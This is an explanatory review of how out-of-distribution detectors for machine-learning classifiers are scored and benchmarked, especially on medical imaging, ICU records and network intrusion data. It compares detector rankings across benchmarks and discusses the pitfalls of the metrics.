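# Validating out-of-distribution detectors for medical diagnosis and cybersecurity

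## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it usually tested?

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model. It measures how much each new input differs from the model's training data and flags those that differ too much, so that a person can review them before anyone acts on the model's answer. Detectors are needed because a classifier returns an answer for every input in the right format, even when none of the answers it can give is correct.

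Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, used a public collection of frontal chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They trained a classifier on ten of these findings and withheld the other four: enlarged heart, nodule, mass and pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. Given an X-ray showing pneumothorax, the classifier still produces its ten outputs, none of which represents pneumothorax. Even if all ten are correct, the result omits the finding that the patient needs treated.

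Network defence has the same problem. Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, trained classifiers on records of network connections, each a row of 20 numbers such as the duration of the connection and the packets sent each way. One classifier labelled each record as benign traffic, password guessing against file-transfer servers, or one of two kinds of flooding attack. On new records from those four classes, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was above 99%. But it also gives one of those four labels to a record of botnet traffic, which was not in its training data, and if the label is "benign", nobody investigates the record.

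### What counts as out of distribution

The primary model is the one that makes the diagnosis or sorts the network traffic. An in-distribution input is of the kind found in the primary model's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from that data in some way that the study has to specify. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition, in which one distribution is OOD relative to another if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the other has practically none. By this definition, photographs of cars are OOD for a classifier of animals. Most medical and network cases are less clear-cut, and in practice a study's OOD inputs are whatever the researchers collected and labelled as OOD.

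Inputs can differ from the training data in appearance or in class. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while the classes stay the same, for example because of a new X-ray scanner or a new office network. Semantic shift is the arrival of a class absent from training, such as an unseen disease or a new type of attack. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines both in terms of an input $X$ and its class $C$. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes between training and use but $P(C \mid X)$ does not, and under semantic shift the reverse is true. Holding $P(X)$ fixed under semantic shift has to be an idealisation, because if X-rays of a new disease had the same distribution as the training X-rays, no detector that works from the image alone could pick them out.

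Whether an input is a semantic shift or a shift in appearance depends partly on the classifier's labels. A new attack is a semantic shift for a classifier that names attacks, because the attack's name is not among its labels. For a classifier that outputs only "benign" or "malicious", the same attack has a correct label, so the shift is in appearance. Corsini and Yang trained both kinds of classifier and argue that shifts in network traffic occur mostly in the features of the records and less in their labels.

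Researchers also grade OOD inputs as near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly differ from it, though there is no fixed scale. For the chest X-ray classifier, the collapsed lung is near-OOD and a photograph of a cat is far-OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks by Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, includes a model that separates Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in brain MRI scans. For this model, they count MRI scans with stroke lesions as near-OOD and MRI scans of the abdomen as far-OOD. They also count CT scans from the same group of patients as near-OOD, although the diagnoses are unchanged, because they expect a classifier trained on MRI to be unreliable on CT.

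OOD detection overlaps with anomaly detection and open-set recognition. Anomaly detection looks for data points that stand out from the rest, which can include rare members of the training distribution. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to sort known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. Researchers usually simulate the unknown classes by withholding some classes of a single dataset, whereas they usually test OOD detection with inputs from other datasets. Both opening examples could also be described as open-set problems. Corsini and Yang acknowledge this about their example, but keep the wider term because traffic can also shift without any new class appearing.

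### From a score to a flag

A detector reduces each input $x$ to a single number, the score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } S(x) \geq \lambda.$$

Here a larger score means a more abnormal input. Some of the quantities below are larger for more normal inputs, so we negate them to get a score.

Developers often set the threshold $\lambda$ without any OOD data. They run the detector on in-distribution inputs held out from training and choose $\lambda$ so that 95% of them pass. Corsini and Yang set the thresholds of four of their six detectors this way. This rule fixes the false alarm rate at one in twenty in-distribution inputs, which may be far more than a hospital or a security team can check.

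The detectors that follow are post-hoc, meaning that a developer adds them to a trained primary model without changing it. Other methods change how the model is trained. Outlier Exposure, for example, shows the classifier real outliers during training and pushes it towards giving every class equal probability on those inputs.

### Scores from the model's confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$ for class $k$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the oldest detector in common use takes the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability:

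$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an input logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the maximum softmax probability is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. A second input, with logits 1, 0.5 and 0, has a maximum softmax probability of 0.51. A detector that flags everything below 0.6 would flag only the second input.

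The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, comes from the same logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

For logits 4, 1 and 0 the energy is −4.07, and higher energy means a more abnormal input. Energy and softmax probability differ when all the logits shift together. Adding 6 to each gives 10, 7 and 6. The softmax probability is still 0.94, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, but the energy falls to −10.07. Energy keeps the information about overall size that softmax discards, and this information seems useful. In tests with small photographs, Wang and colleagues found that energy and the largest raw logit, which also keeps size, tended to do best. They also found that the network's internal activations were larger for in-distribution images than for unfamiliar ones.

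### Scores from the model's features

The second-to-last layer of a neural network represents each input $x$ as a vector of numbers called its features, written $f(x)$ here. Feature-based detectors measure how far $f(x)$ is from the feature vectors of the training data.

The Mahalanobis detector summarises each training class $c$ by its mean feature vector $\mu_c$ and describes the spread around the means with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. An input's score is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, after allowing for that spread:

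$$D(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to departures in directions where the training data varies more. A departure of 3 units adds 9 to the score along a direction with variance 1, but only 1 along an independent direction with variance 9, because ordinary inputs often vary that much in the second direction. The method works well to the extent that each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud.

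The k-nearest-neighbour detector drops that assumption. It sorts the training inputs by their distance from the new one in feature space and takes the distance to the $k$-th of them, $x_{(k)}$:

$$D_k(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x_{(k)}) \rVert.$$

Corsini and Yang set $k$ to 25 and search only the training records of the class that the classifier predicted. Dropping the assumption means storing the training features wherever the detector runs.

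ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines information from a classifier's features and its logits. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM measures how much of a new input's feature vector lies outside those directions, rescales that length to the size of a typical logit, and appends it to the real logits as the logit of an extra, imaginary class. The score is the softmax probability of that class, which rises when more of the feature vector lies outside the main directions or when the logits for the real classes are lower.

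Density models fit a probability distribution to the training inputs, or to their features, and flag inputs in low-density regions. This is hard to do well for complicated data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, cite several studies in which generative models gave OOD inputs a higher likelihood than in-distribution ones. Corsini and Yang left density models out of their comparison, partly because such models do not always scale and rely on assumptions that need checking.

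Li and colleagues object more broadly to the first two families, and go as far as calling the whole approach misconceived. A confidence score measures doubt about which known class to assign, and a feature score measures distance in a representation trained to tell the known classes apart. Both scores often correlate with an input being OOD, but neither measures it. How well they track it depends on the data and has to be tested empirically.

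### The standard test

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set the pattern for most later tests. They trained classifiers on standard image datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They mixed the test images with images from unrelated datasets, or with random noise, and measured how well the maximum softmax probability separated the two groups. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from this paper, and re-using existing datasets made evaluation easier at a time when anomaly research often relied on low-quality or proprietary data.

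The usual summary of such a test is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. A detector that is no better than chance gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. Suppose higher scores mean more abnormal, three in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.4 and 0.9. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three in-distribution scores, and the score of 0.4 is higher than two of them. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

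AUROC depends only on how a detector's scores are ranked, so a detector can do well even if its individual scores make no sense. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. The AUROC for digits against noise was still 90%, because real digits mostly got higher confidence. For CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 95%.

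The AUROC dropped when the unfamiliar material was similar to the training data. The same paper includes a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text. The AUROC was 80% for tweets and 61% for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

### OpenOOD

Later papers copied the pattern with different datasets and settings, which made their results hard to compare. OpenOOD, a shared benchmark and code library, was meant to fix this. Its first paper, *OpenOOD* (2022), describes the common practice it standardised, which is to treat one whole dataset as in-distribution and others that share no classes with it as OOD. Zhang and colleagues describe the next version, which runs this test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), ImageNet-1K (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

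For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The team removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 scenes because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes, and the team found no clear semantic line between near and far, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how hard they were to detect. The result that near-OOD is harder is therefore true by construction on ImageNet-1K.

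The 2024 paper also fixed some flaws in testing. Researchers had often tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they then tested on, so the new version supplies separate validation images whose classes differ from those in the test images. For methods that train on outliers, the first version had let the training outliers share classes with the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this flaw in their project's first version turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

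Their AUROC figures for the five post-hoc detectors described above, in per cent:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |

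Of the five methods, the nearest-neighbour detector has the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, the best near-OOD score belongs to the maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest method, and the nearest-neighbour detector is about five points behind. Mahalanobis distance does respectably on CIFAR-10 but is close to chance on near-OOD ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods and found no consistent winner. All these results are for everyday images, and Gutbrod and colleagues found that the rankings change again on medical data.

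OpenOOD's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six benchmarks and 40 methods, all for image classification. Four of the six are the tests just described. The other two are "full-spectrum" versions of the ImageNet tests, which add blurred, restyled or re-collected images of the known classes and count them as in-distribution, so a detector is penalized for flagging them. OpenOOD's code repository also lists a test built on COVID chest X-rays, with CT scans and bone X-rays as near-OOD, but its maintainers concentrate on the CIFAR and ImageNet tests. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the repository's front page from June 2026, lists more than 60 methods and still shows version 1.5, from June 2023, as the latest release. Contributors have kept adding detectors, but the OOD tests still focus on photographs and include no network traffic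 or malware.

### False alarms, misses and the two meanings of FPR@95

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a detector in use has only one. Two error rates describe its performance at that threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs it lets through. In the example with five inputs, a threshold of 0.5 flags one of the three in-distribution inputs (a false-alarm rate of 33%) and lets through one of the two OOD inputs (a miss rate of 50%). As the threshold rises, the false-alarm rate falls or stays the same, while the miss rate rises or stays the same.

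A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a poor pair of error rates at a given threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a variant of the softmax score that shrinks the logits and slightly alters the input before scoring it. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier and a single threshold, set to give 5% false alarms. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of those from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 50.9% of the images of house numbers. The AUROC for the house numbers was 89.9%, which rates as "good" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, though they call the scale debatable.

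Many papers therefore also report an error rate at a fixed operating point, most commonly FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. FPR@95 can refer to two different measurements, because researchers disagree about which group is "positive".

Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so FPR@95 is a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so FPR@95 is a miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass. Lower is better under both conventions, so it is easy to confuse them without noticing.

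The two conventions for FPR@95 can give very different numbers for the same detector. Suppose that 90 of 100 OOD inputs score higher than any ordinary input, and the other ten have scores distributed exactly like those of ordinary inputs. If the threshold lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass, the detector misses nearly all of those ten, and FPR@95 is the miss rate, about 10%. If the threshold is instead set to catch 95 of the 100 OOD inputs, the detector has to catch five of those ten. The threshold then drops to the median ordinary score, so the detector flags half of all ordinary inputs and FPR@95 is 50%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the convention and is 95%.

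Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that make each choice and some that never state theirs. Even when a paper states its choice, its metrics may not match. Gutbrod and colleagues say that OOD samples are positive, but define FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the in-distribution data is correctly classified. Together, these statements would make FPR@95 equal 5% for every detector, because the false positives would be the remaining 5% of in-distribution data. The definition makes sense only if FPR@95 is a miss rate, the share of OOD samples that the detector accepts as in-distribution.

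## Do methods that lead on everyday photographs also lead on medical data?

Methods that lead on everyday photographs mostly do not lead on medical data. In the most direct test, OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues ran the same 24 post-hoc detectors on medical images and on ImageNet-1K photographs. On near-OOD images, three of the four best detectors on medical data were the three worst on photographs. It is harder to say why. An unfamiliar medical image often comes from a different scanner or hospital and also shows a different disease, and detectors respond very differently to these changes.

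### Three medical benchmarks

OpenMIBOOD combines 14 datasets into three benchmarks, each with its own primary model.

For tissue slides, the primary model sorts small crops from stained tumour samples into dividing cells, cells that only look like they are dividing, and everything else. Its training slides show one type of cancer and come from one scanner. The near-OOD crops show six other types of cancer, some in dogs. The far-OOD crops show cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains.

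For surgical video, the model classifies frames from gallbladder operations by the instrument they show, or as showing none. The near-OOD frames show other instruments in gallbladder operations, bowel operations, and kidney operations on pigs. The far-OOD frames show bowel polyps and cataract surgery.

For brain scans, the model is the Alzheimer's classifier described earlier. Its near-OOD data also includes MRI scans with large tumours.

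Each benchmark also has images with covariate shift alone: tissue slides from other scanners, video frames with surgical smoke, and brain scans from a withheld scanner or with a different MRI setting. Gutbrod and colleagues count it as a success when a detector flags these images, but researchers disagree about whether it should.

They rank the detectors by average near-OOD AUROC, because a missed near-OOD image is the likeliest to end in a misdiagnosis. The table sets ten of the 24 against their near-OOD results on ImageNet-1K, with ranks in brackets:

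| Detector | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 96.14 (1) | 54.48 (23) |
| ViM | 80.74 (2) | 72.08 (19) |
| Residual | 79.82 (3) | 48.37 (24) |
| Mahalanobis | 78.61 (4) | 55.44 (22) |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 71.58 (5) | 71.10 (20) |
| SCALE | 59.67 (10) | 81.36 (1) |
| ASH | 57.57 (12) | 79.63 (2) |
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.19 (17) | 76.02 (12) |
| Energy | 48.81 (22) | 76.35 (11) |
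| DICE | 44.54 (24) | 75.23 (15) |

MDSEns is a version of the Mahalanobis detector that measures distance at many layers of the network. Residual is ViM without the logits. SCALE, ASH and DICE are variants of energy. SCALE and ASH adjust the second-to-last layer's activations before computing the energy score, and DICE drops the last layer's less important weights.

The five detectors that do best on medical images all use features, and of these only ViM also uses logits. SCALE and ASH, which lead on photographs, are mediocre on medical images, and energy and DICE do worse than chance there.

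The averages hide large differences between the benchmarks. ViM has an AUROC of 98.4% on brain scans, 81.1% on surgical video and 62.7% on tissue slides. The maximum softmax probability stays between 50% and 56% on all three. Even ViM's average would be hard to live with: to catch 95% of near-OOD images, it flags 49% of ordinary images, against 92% for the maximum softmax probability. (Despite the paper's definition, these must be false-alarm rates. Every value for the tissue slides is a whole number of 251sts, and Gutbrod and colleagues list 251 ordinary test crops.)

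These figures come from few ordinary images and few models. The team trained one classifier per benchmark, from a single random seed. The ordinary test sets hold 251 tissue crops, 427 video frames and 181 brain scans, and all 427 frames come from one patient's operation. The classifiers' F1 scores are only 82%, 80% and 74%, which puts confidence-based detectors at a disadvantage because they depend on the classifier's output.

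### Why the best result may mislead

MDSEns scores 15 points higher than ViM, but Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector uses only the network's second-to-last layer, which mainly represents the information needed to identify the class. MDSEns also uses the early layers, which respond to edges, shapes and colours. These features change with the scanner and the stain, regardless of the disease.

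The tissue benchmark makes it possible to separate the two kinds of change, because its slides come in groups, or domains, that differ from the training slides in known ways. AUROC in per cent:

| What differs from the training slides | Domains | MDSEns | ViM | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the scanner | 1b, 1c | 98.6, 99.8 | 59.0, 60.5 | 51.7, 55.0 |
| Cell type only | 5, 7 | 71.5, 73.8 | 62.0, 50.7 | 60.2, 53.7 |
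| Cell type and scanner or stain | 2, 3, 4, 6a, 6b | 99.0–99.7 | 61.1–69.1 | 51.8–58.9 |

MDSEns almost perfectly separates the crops in domain 6a, where the species, scanner and institution all differ from those in training. In domain 5, only the cell type changes, and its AUROC drops to 71.5%. To catch 95% of the crops from domain 5, it has to flag 84% of ordinary crops. It would therefore be of little use for warning a pathologist about an unfamiliar tumour, but very useful for alerting a technician that the scanner had been replaced.

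ViM's lead over the maximum softmax probability also disappears when only the cell type changes. Averaged over domains 5 and 7, ViM scores 56.3% and the maximum softmax probability scores 56.9%.

MDSEns had a further advantage because its weights were fitted to the same kinds of shift that appear in the test. It learns how to weight the distances from its layers through a logistic regression on validation images that include OOD examples. These examples come from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, though from different slides, videos or scans. Most other detectors used them only to choose one or two settings, such as the number of neighbours. A hospital cannot fit the weights this way for a disease or scanner it has not yet encountered.

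Even so, MDSEns detects light surgical smoke poorly, with an AUROC of 45.7%, against 84.4% for heavy smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues note that light smoke often drifts through parts of the frame that contain no instrument. A classifier trained to name instruments makes little use of those parts, so its features hardly change. The researchers expect smoke to affect an organ classifier more. They also write that Residual detects light smoke well and ViM does not, but their detailed results show the opposite, with 39.1% for Residual and 63.6% for ViM.

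### Confident answers to unfamiliar images

A confidence-based detector works only if the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. On surgical video, the classifier was often more confident on the unfamiliar images. When it labelled frames "Grasper", a type of forceps, its mean softmax probability was 79.07% for familiar frames and 94.04% for frames from the pig operations, which show robotic instruments.

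Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of most of these frames lay close to those of the grasper frames. They suspect that the classifier tends to predict "Grasper" for any instrument that does not clearly belong to another class. Confidence-based detectors had an average AUROC of 33.7% on the pig operations, and energy had 14.4%.

Inverting the score would turn an AUROC of 14.4% into 85.6%, but a developer would have to know in advance to invert it. On the far-OOD tissue crops, energy has an AUROC of 84.5% without inversion, so inverting it there would lower the AUROC to 15.5%.

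Not all feature-based detectors worked on the pig operations. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 94.8%, but the nearest-neighbour detector had only 40.9%, probably because frames of robotic instruments are close to training frames of graspers in feature space. The robotic-instrument frames may still differ from the training data in directions where the training features barely vary, and Mahalanobis distance gives those differences heavy weight.

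The polyp images produced the same reversal, with the classifier giving them higher "No-Instrument" scores than it gave ordinary frames. This is less worrying here because 990 of the 1,000 polyp images contain no instrument, so that answer is usually correct. The benchmark still counts a detector as failing if it doesn't flag them, which helps explain why ViM, oddly, does worse on far-OOD surgical images (55.3%) than on near-OOD ones (81.1%).

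### Is there something special about medical images?

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the ranking changes because medical images vary less. The standard deviation of pixel intensity is 0.148 in their tissue images and 0.149 in their surgical images, compared with 0.226 in ImageNet-1K. Medical classifiers also tend to have few classes. Both might make the features of the training images cluster more tightly, so an unfamiliar image would stand out. The richer textures of photographs might suit detectors that use class probabilities.

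This is a conjecture, because the team did not vary pixel variance or the number of classes to see whether the ranking changed. They leave that question to future research. Their results fit the conjecture only loosely. The tissue and surgical images have almost the same variation in intensity, yet purely feature-based detectors lead confidence-based ones by 21 points on surgical video and by 10 on tissue (5 without MDSEns).

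*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a benchmark of photographs whose OOD images come from inside the ImageNet-1K validation set. It tests 21 post-hoc detectors on eight primary models, and for every model a Mahalanobis-family detector is the best or within 2.3 points of the best. Detectors that reshape activations or weights, such as SCALE, ASH and DICE, are the weakest group. So the ranking can reverse even when all the images are photographs, and Mahalanobis distance does not need low pixel variance to do well. The choice of OOD images and primary model seems to matter at least as much as the subject of the pictures.

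### Earlier medical tests

Cao and colleagues had already reported such a reversal in 2020. They compared detectors for four primary models, one each for frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and slides of lymph nodes. They described their best methods as "almost opposite" to those of Shafaei and colleagues (2018), who had tested on photographs. Cao and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the data and tasks, because they used the same code as the earlier study for the methods both tested and searched extensively for good settings.

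Cao and colleagues got their best results with a simple method, a logistic regression trained on the classifier's features to separate ordinary images from examples of OOD images. Mahalanobis distance was also among the best, though slower to set up and run. Like MDSEns, the logistic regression learned from OOD examples, but its test was stricter. For the frontal X-rays, Cao and colleagues divided the unrelated images into 14 groups, took the OOD training examples from three groups chosen at random, and tested the detector on the other eleven. They repeated this with different draws, whereas in OpenMIBOOD the OOD images for fitting and for testing come from the same datasets.

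The tests covered three situations separately. Many detectors could reject images unrelated to the task, such as a hand X-ray given to a chest model, and incorrectly prepared images, such as a side view given to a model for frontal views. But when the X-rays showed findings withheld from training, no detector did significantly better than random guessing across the repeated trials, for either the frontal or the side-view model.

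In OpenMIBOOD, by contrast, ViM has an AUROC of 98.2% for brain scans with stroke lesions, which the classifier had also never seen. The difference is more likely due to where the images came from than to a real contradiction or to progress in detection. Cao and colleagues took the withheld findings from the same X-ray collections as the training images, so little differed except the disease. The stroke scans come from a separate collection of 33 patient cohorts. ViM also scores 97.6% on brain scans from the withheld scanner, whose patients have the same two diagnoses as those in training. It could therefore be separating the stroke scans by their origin without detecting the strokes at all. The drop on tissue domains 5 and 7 also suggests this.

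Results also fail to carry over from one medical test to another. The Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge has two sets of ordinary data, brain MRI scans from healthy adults and abdominal CT scans from patients over 50. Entrants must flag test scans with synthetic alterations or unseen medical conditions. According to *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023), the winners in 2020 and 2021 added artificial defects to healthy scans and trained a network to locate them.

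In *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), the runners-up in one track of the 2022 challenge re-ran the winning entry on their own, broader benchmark and reported an AUROC of only 56% on CT scans. They argue that MOOD relies mostly on synthetic anomalies of a known type, which rewards methods that imitate them. They had an interest in showing that the winner could be beaten, but their result fits the wider pattern. Gutbrod and colleagues also note that performance in the challenge varied greatly with the type of anomaly.

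### Hospital records

Medical data also includes tables of patient measurements, which can be used to check whether the advantage of feature-based detectors depends on images. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, used two public databases of intensive-care patients, eICU (54,826 patients after filtering) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). Their primary models predicted death in hospital using data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They compared 17 post-hoc detectors on three types of neural network, as well as seven density models, and averaged each result over five runs.

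For far-OOD data they used patients from the other database. For near-OOD data they split a single database, for example by training on patients over 70 and treating younger ones as OOD, or by training on patients first admitted to a cardiac unit and treating those from other units as OOD. AUROC in per cent, with MIMIC-IV as the training database:

| Network | Detector | Other database | Other first unit | Younger patients |
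|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward | Mahalanobis | 98.9 | 68.0 | 53.8 |
| Plain feed-forward | Maximum softmax | 13.4 | 66.0 | 52.4 |
| ResNet | Mahalanobis | 99.7 | 74.0 | 55.4 |
| ResNet | Maximum softmax | 19.5 | 65.0 | 53.9 |
| Transformer | Mahalanobis | 94.2 | 77.8 | 50.1 |
| Transformer | Maximum softmax | 66.1 | 77.6 | 53.4 |

The choice of detector matters most for patients from the other database, who are the easiest to detect. The result for these patients agrees with OpenMIBOOD. Mahalanobis distance is excellent, and the softmax score is far below chance on two of the three networks. The softmax score reaches 66.1% on the transformer, a network that uses attention to relate the input variables to each other. For patients from other hospital units, the two detectors perform equally on the transformer, and for younger patients all results are close to chance.

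The size of the reversal also depends on the training data. When the plain network is trained on eICU, the softmax score is 51.2% instead of 13.4%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the wider range of hospitals in eICU makes the classifier less overconfident.

A 65-year-old may not clearly count as OOD for a model of patients over 70, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues accept that overlap between the groups may explain the poor near-OOD results. They therefore also created clearly abnormal inputs by multiplying one measurement in a patient's record by 10, 100 or 1,000, repeating this with 100 choices of measurement. On eICU with the ResNet, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 74.4% to 88.9% and 91.3% as the factor grew. The AUROC of the softmax score fell from 49.4% to 35.1% and 16.8%, because the classifier became more confident in its predictions as the records became more extreme.

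Density models, which are rarely included in tests on photographs, did well here. An autoencoder, which compresses each record and measures how badly it reconstructs it, scored 99.8% on patients from the other database and 79.4% on those from other units, higher than any post-hoc detector on the ResNet or the plain network. But another density model, a normalising flow, had an AUROC of 100% for far-OOD patients when trained on eICU and 31.8% for patients from other units in MIMIC-IV, so its result in one test did not predict its result in the other.

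Both databases cover intensive care, where staff measure patients unusually often, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold for sparser records. Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), again concludes that current methods catch obvious OOD patients but struggle with subtler shifts. It also reports that predictions were less accurate for OOD patients in two applications, comparing the quality of intensive-care units and predicting falls. The primary model's predictions may therefore still need checking for patients whom detectors struggle to identify.

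### Survival prediction from CT scans

All the primary models so far choose between classes. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested detectors on models that estimate how a patient's risk changes over time. The study used CT scans taken between 2005 and 2017 from 2,366 people with head and neck cancer. It predicted four outcomes: overall survival, and survival without the cancer returning locally, in the same region, or elsewhere in the body.

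The OOD scans differed from the training scans in one recorded setting at a time: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness or X-ray tube current. For slice thickness, the training scans had 2 mm slices and the OOD scans had 2.5 mm slices. The team trained 16 models, one for each combination of four outcomes and four settings, and tested each on 100 ordinary and 100 OOD scans.

The nine existing detectors tested performed at or below chance for overall survival. Averaged over the four settings, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 49.7% and energy had 41.4%. For the other outcomes, the best of the nine reached between 52% and 55%. All nine use logits, so the comparison doesn't show how a purely feature-based detector such as Mahalanobis distance would have performed.

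Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversed scores to what a logit means in a survival model. Energy relies on familiar inputs having large logits. In their survival models, training pushes the logits for early intervals towards negative values, because most patients have no event in those intervals. Familiar scans then have strongly negative logits, while unfamiliar scans have logits closer to zero, so energy scores the familiar scans as more abnormal.

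Their alternative, HazardDev, uses the hazard, which is the probability that the event happens in an interval given that it has not happened before:

$$h(t_i \mid x) = \frac{P(T = t_i \mid x)}{P(T \geq t_i \mid x)}, \qquad \text{HazardDev}(x) = \sum_i \left( h(t_i \mid x) - \bar{h}(t_i) \right).$$

Here $T$ is the time of the event and $\bar{h}(t_i)$ is the average hazard over the training patients. HazardDev's average AUROC was between 56% and 59% for the four outcomes, which is better than the alternatives but still weak. With 100 scans in each group, a single AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points.

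Subtracting the average $\bar{h}(t_i)$ doesn't change how patients rank, because the average is the same for every patient. HazardDev therefore ranks them by total predicted hazard, which is a drawback because a patient with an ordinary scan and an aggressive tumour also gets a high score.

Unlike the other benchmarks, CURE-OOD also compares how easy a shift is to detect with how much it harms the predictions. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with the concordance index, which reflects how often a model correctly ranks two patients by risk. A change in exposure time lowered the index only from 0.73 to 0.69 for overall survival, but from 0.89 to 0.59 for survival without distant spread. HazardDev's AUROC was almost the same in the two cases, at 62% and 65%. Over all 16 combinations, the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and HazardDev's AUROC was 0.05. A higher detection ranking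 is therefore weak evidence that a detector will detect the shifts that matter most to patients.

### Models that compare images with text

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text and can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested seven medical models of this kind with eight detection methods in three medical fields. Their OOD images included images with unfamiliar diagnoses, images that differed in quality or type of scan, and ordinary photographs from ImageNet.

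No method performed best in every test. In the published reviews, one of the paper's reviewers thought that a method called MCM stood out. MCM applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the class descriptions and takes the largest value, so it closely resembles the maximum softmax probability. The reviewer's assessment is therefore hard to reconcile with a general rule that confidence scores fail on medical images. However, the similarities come from comparing feature vectors, so for these models there is no clear distinction between confidence-based and feature-based detectors.

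Ju and colleagues also gave the models richer class descriptions, written by GPT-4o and checked by clinicians, with details such as the organ and the type of lesion. With a few training images per class, these descriptions helped most with changes in quality or type of scan. In some set-ups they made the models worse at rejecting ordinary photographs. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialised medical training, which leaves them less able to recognise photographs as foreign. So here too, the usual order of difficulty can reverse, and an ordinary photograph can be harder to reject than a blurred retinal image.

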